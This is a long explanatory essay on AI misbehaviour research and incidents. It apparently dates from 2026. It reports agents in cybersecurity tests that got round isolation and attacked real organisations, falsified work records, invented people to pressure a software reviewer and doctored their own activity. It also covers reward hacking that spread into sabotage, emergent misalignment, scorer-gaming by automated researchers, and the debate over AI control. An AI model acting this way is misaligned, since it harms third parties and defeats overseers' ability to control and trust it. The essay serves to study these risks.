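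Shah and colleagues say that a system has a capability if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would bring it out, and that its behaviour fits a goal if the system does well at the corresponding task. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system could do what its designers intended, but its behaviour fits some other goal. Like Soares's talk of systems that "care about outcomes", this definition does not require the system to have desires, so "goal" means less here than it usually does. For example, "follow the partner" and "go wherever the partner has just been" describe the same runs, so researchers would need further tests to predict what the agent would do if the partner stood still.

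Shah and colleagues found a mild example in Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. They showed it ten examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher often asked, "What's 6?" It gave the right total once the user had answered. This error is harmless, and the other experiments used agents in small simulated worlds. The catastrophes the paper goes on to describe are hypothetical.

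### From bad code to bad advice

In more recent experiments on language models, misbehaviour spread much further from the training that caused it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, extra training on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of such questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 6% of the time.

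The flawed code was not enough by itself to cause this. In a comparison run, the researchers used the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a computer security class, and that model did not turn hostile. The most likely explanation is that training on secretly harmful help made the model more likely to be harmful in general, whereas training on harmless help with the same code did not. If the system were limited to recall or to surface rules about code, the training should not have changed what it said about humanity. The result is therefore hard for sceptics to explain, because the model seems to have learned a very abstract pattern that nobody wanted it to learn.

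Attempts to repeat the result on other models had mixed success. Betley and colleagues got a much weaker effect, about 5% on the selected questions, from the open model that behaved most like GPT-4o. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, note that this model also became less competent, with only about two thirds of its answers making sense. Using other training data, such as bad medical advice, they produced models that gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent 99% of the time. The effect is real, but its strength depends heavily on the model and the data, and in some cases damage to the model is part of the effect.

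Nobody would deliberately train an assistant on sabotage and then sell it, but the same trouble can arise more naturally through reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could not lose.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Anthropic, examines what else a model learns when it learns to do this. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew allowed such cheating. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to show more misbehaviour of quite different kinds in tests. When the researchers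 asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of trials.

Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Training it with instructions that said cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model went on cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This fits the comparison with the security class, where the model's acts also stayed the same and only their apparent meaning changed.

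The experiment is limited because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. It is good evidence that reward hacking can spread into worse behaviour, but not that it usually does. When it does spread, the model keeps its programming skill, and people who see only its polite conversation could easily miss the change.

### What broader training repairs

Training on more varied examples is a simple remedy for many of these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to fetch it. Shah and colleagues had similar success with a game in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around it during training, and in longer games it kept collecting shields after the monsters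 were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games had met situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

Retraining can also reverse the damage in language models. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that retraining on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a model that had turned broadly hostile.

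The most ambitious evidence for this view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which came out in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. These included deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the results.

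The study measures progress by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

In an invented example, a model that gave honest answers 40% of the time before the extra training and 91% afterwards would have closed (91 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 85% of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which stopped them from ignoring a difficult test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

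For each of the ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the best idea from human researchers. The humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents. Progress was also uneven. Runs that the team used to test parts of the set-up closed less than 30% of the gap on sycophancy.

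Most of the target models were small, but Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. Training on about 2,400 examples brought its score in a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported success in March with another automated system, on sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards).

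This is strong evidence that learned shortcuts need not be permanent. Unlike a beetle, a model can be given half an hour of extra training to correct one. But when the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the repair depends on having several good tests of the same fault. The agents also took shortcuts. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

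The study did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which MacDiarmid and colleagues saw misbehaviour appear. It also did not follow the repaired models into everyday use, or check whether the training had damaged abilities other than mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The method cannot repair a fault that has no test, such as KataGo's weakness around rings. Professionals and enthusiasts had studied the program's games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until they trained a program to look for one.

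## Whether a system without understanding can slip out of control

The sceptic's last inference is that a pattern matcher, in any of the three senses, wants nothing and so will not resist human control. Until 2026, both sides had to argue about this from thought experiments and small games. That year, AI agents in several security tests went beyond what their testers intended and attacked real organisations. Their behaviour is direct evidence about whether a system needs desires to get round a restriction, though it does not settle what goes on inside them.

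### Tools, roles and persistence

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the sceptic's answer, which is that AI models, even superintelligent ones, do nothing until people tell them to. It argues that developers have to build purposes into the models, which only appear to have purposes of their own. A sceptic could conclude that only the people who use AI are dangerous.

The Brookings article adds that a tool can do harm if its instructions are slightly wrong. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, and it went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Researchers told GPT-4 to hire somebody to get it past a test that keeps programs out of websites, and it persuaded the worker by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight, though nobody had asked it to lie. The article denies that AI has goals of its own, but calls it extremely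 risky to build a superintelligence before solving this problem.

A language model can also act without wanting anything by playing a part. Its training text is full of characters, from loyal servants to burglars, and a prompt that sets a scene makes it more likely to write what one of them would say or do. When the model is an agent, the burglar's next line may be a command that opens a real door, even though, as a sceptic can fairly say, a burglar in a story doesn't want anything. An actor who thinks his gun is a prop can still shoot somebody. Role play may explain why a model appears to have a motive, but it doesn't make the act harmless, and it adds a danger of its own because the model has to distinguish the story from actions with real effects.

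Training on long tasks gives a more general reason to expect trouble. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers train a model on 1,000 such tasks and the obvious route works in 600 of them. A model that stops when that route is blocked succeeds 600 times. A model that looks for other permitted routes might succeed 850 times. A model that also takes forbidden routes when the scoring program cannot detect them might succeed 900 times, and training would favour it even if nobody meant to reward rule-breaking. The model gets round the restrictions whether people call this behaviour a goal or a habit.

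### What happened in the tests

Developers test a model's hacking skills by asking it to break into practice computers and bring back a hidden piece of data. They often switch off the filters that would block such a request from an ordinary user, to find out the most the model can do.

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on such tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

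Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the required answers anyway, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place a check on how the agents got their answers, so they could have passed without attacking anybody.

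Words like "expected" and "motive" here describe what the agents wrote and did, and imply nothing about feelings. A model can describe itself wrongly, as Claude did when it explained how it adds. But these agents' actions fit their words, since most of their joint projects before the attack were also attempts to fool the scorer. The evidence is also limited because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and had to let OpenAI remove anything it did not want to make public.

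After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left internet access on, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

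The three models involved behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on each time. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then dismissed the concern. It took the 2026 date on the computers as proof that the scene was staged. When its harmful code began to run on 15 real systems, it took them for scripted parts of the test. The jewel beetle also had plenty of evidence that his bottle was not a female, but he could not have explained it away. The third model, a newer one that Anthropic was using for research, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

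The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 19 in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that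 a second testing firm disclosed incidents on the same day.

| Who ran the tests | Internet access | How the behaviour came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker to the FBI |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Anthropic searched its records, up to three months later |
| AISI | Allowed on purpose | A security alert, three days after the behaviour began |

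Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher never thought to forbid.

### Poor containment or competent pursuit

Many security specialists blame the people who ran the tests. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. She thinks talk of autonomy and intent helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its models look powerful. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity whom Häggström quotes in *Going rogue*, says that if anything failed, "it isn't that the AI wanted to hack something". People built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, then relaxed the normal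 security controls. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objects to commentators who called the communicating agents secret civilisations.

Much of the evidence supports this reading. OpenAI had set impossible tasks by mistake, Anthropic had given its models false information, and AISI had neither told its agents to leave real people alone nor watched the runs live. Anthropic's models got in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents never copied themselves out of the company's computers.

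However, the conditions of the tests cannot explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of bounds. AISI also gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of test, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs compared with 3% for Sol. These rates are rough, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. At OpenAI, about 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased model, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, itself a sceptical essay. If poor containment were the whole story, it would be hard to see why one model made so much more use of it than another. (OpenAI has a term for the unreleased model, "highly-persistent internal model".)

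METR also found that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the other agents. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, and they had succeeded in over 7% of the records METR examined, though only in small trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, says the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool the scorer. But people use the same records to supervise agents, and a falsified record would mislead them just as well.

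Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, combines the two readings. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's way of testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done the same for years. But he thinks models are now capable enough for a badly contained test to damage real systems. AISI similarly says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

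This evidence shows that even if an AI system wants nothing, it may still resist control. Agents got round a barrier that OpenAI had built to limit them, tampered with records that people would need in order to correct the agents, and, in Opus 4.7's case, continued after recognising that the target was real. These actions can be established without showing that the agents wanted anything. The loss of control was partial and brief, however, and AISI ended every run within an hour of noticing the problem. This is far from an AI system evading people permanently, and a sceptic can still argue that doing so would take much more than persistence.

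### Consistent failures and erratic ones

An AI system that people lose control of for long would presumably have to work steadily towards one result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in that steady way or at random. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter when it tries the same task again. The formula is

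error = bias² + variance

and "incoherence" is variance divided by error, the share of the error that comes from scatter. In the invented example below, a model has to set a dial to 50 and tries four times.

| Settings | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58, 60, 60, 62 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 30, 40, 60, 70 | 0 | 250 | 100% |
| 49, 49, 51, 51 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about matters such as being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Even on a single question, longer attempts disagreed with one another more than shorter ones did, although both were about equally accurate.

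Model size had no such clear effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as scattered as those of smaller models or slightly more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (scattered error), so the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

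Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The evidence supports the sceptics' doubt that such systems could carry out a long scheme, but it doesn't give them a reason to think the systems are safe.

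The strongest objection is to the word "incoherence". RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with tiny errors counts as very incoherent if those errors are random, as in the third row of the table. Such a model could pursue a harmful aim with great skill. He also complains that the claims about size rest on weak evidence, including a survey of people's opinions. In reply, one of the researchers apologised for a sloppy blog post about the work and revised it, but defended the paper. He argued that if a powerful model does pursue the wrong goal, it is better if its copies do not all pursue the same one.

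*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the main result. Longer chains of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so the extra scatter may come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

The incidents show another gap in the measure, which compares separate attempts at one task. The researcher who replied to RobertM acknowledged that the team had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. In AISI's tests, the behaviour was erratic from run to run and absent from 112 of the 122 runs, but in the worst run it was sustained and well organised. Agents at OpenAI also differed. According to the LessWrong version of the METR report, at least one refused to join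 the attack and called it malicious.

Erratic behaviour is not very reassuring when a company runs many copies of an agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board, and a company runs 30,000 agents. The chance that at least one of them starts it is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. At OpenAI, one agent set up the main board, more than 50 others had joined within a few hours, and another agent later handed out hundreds of assignments. Krishnan's comparison to the flash crash fits the way the trouble spread, but trading programs do not divide up work among themselves as the agents did.

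If developers have trained a system for slightly the wrong thing, making it more skilled or more consistent doesn't help, so Hägele and colleagues want relatively more research on reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked for days on how to satisfy a scorer, looks like an example of reward hacking.

### Safety engineering or a slower pace

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating these problems as engineering. Their original essay, AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, calls AI a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is minor, and Narayanan said "we're not AI skeptics" in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why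 AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

For catastrophic risks, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. It opposes drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, arguing that they would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. This position doesn't depend on models being mere pattern matchers, so it is a stronger basis for optimism than the claim that models understand nothing.

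*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, agrees with security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and says known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it rejects the idea that controlling agents is a solved problem and that companies need only apply thirty-year-old techniques. It calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do, and for investment in better methods of control, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in organisational changes that make companies use them.

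People who find the incidents more alarming doubt that such work can keep up. According to AI as Normal Technology, many AI safety researchers expect incidents to become more common and more damaging as models improve, because agents will learn to reason covertly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", with outside evaluators working inside them and coordination on how fast to proceed. Others would go further and limit the training of more powerful models, at least until developers can show that they control the ones they have.

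The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish, after an incident, which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had strengthened the behaviour. The last question matters because, if training on long tasks caused the persistence, isolating the tests better would not remove the cause. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an answer. METR's own investigation covered only the agents' behaviour over a few days. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that the law should force companies to accept investigators as independent as those who examine air crashes.

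Some of this has begun. In mid-November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI now had "somewhat embedded evaluators". He also listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so releases had not stopped. He noted another rise in computer failures, which companies gave assurances were not attacks. In some cases AI had overloaded a system, and in others a rushed repair had crashed it. His tone suggests that he was not reassured. If the companies were right, these failures were ordinary accidents, the kind Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is designed for.

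The two sides largely agree on immediate measures. Tests need secure environments, solvable tasks, and monitoring while agents work, and Anthropic or AISI has promised to improve each of these. Neither side would rely on a model's good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment alone is not enough, and AISI says containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. The two sides also partly agree on "pacing the frontier", which Narayanan and Kapoor would do through standards for how companies govern themselves. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the same events using "normal accident", a term from the study of industrial disasters, and factories and airlines have long had both safety engineers and outside inspectors.

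Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, given enough investment, but those who want to slow down disagree. AISI's admission that its precautions had fallen behind is evidence for slowing down, because AISI is a specialist body whose job is to notice such changes. But this is only one case, and the precautions AISI lacked were well known. An incident in which agents defeated well-run containment would be much stronger evidence that engineering is not enough.
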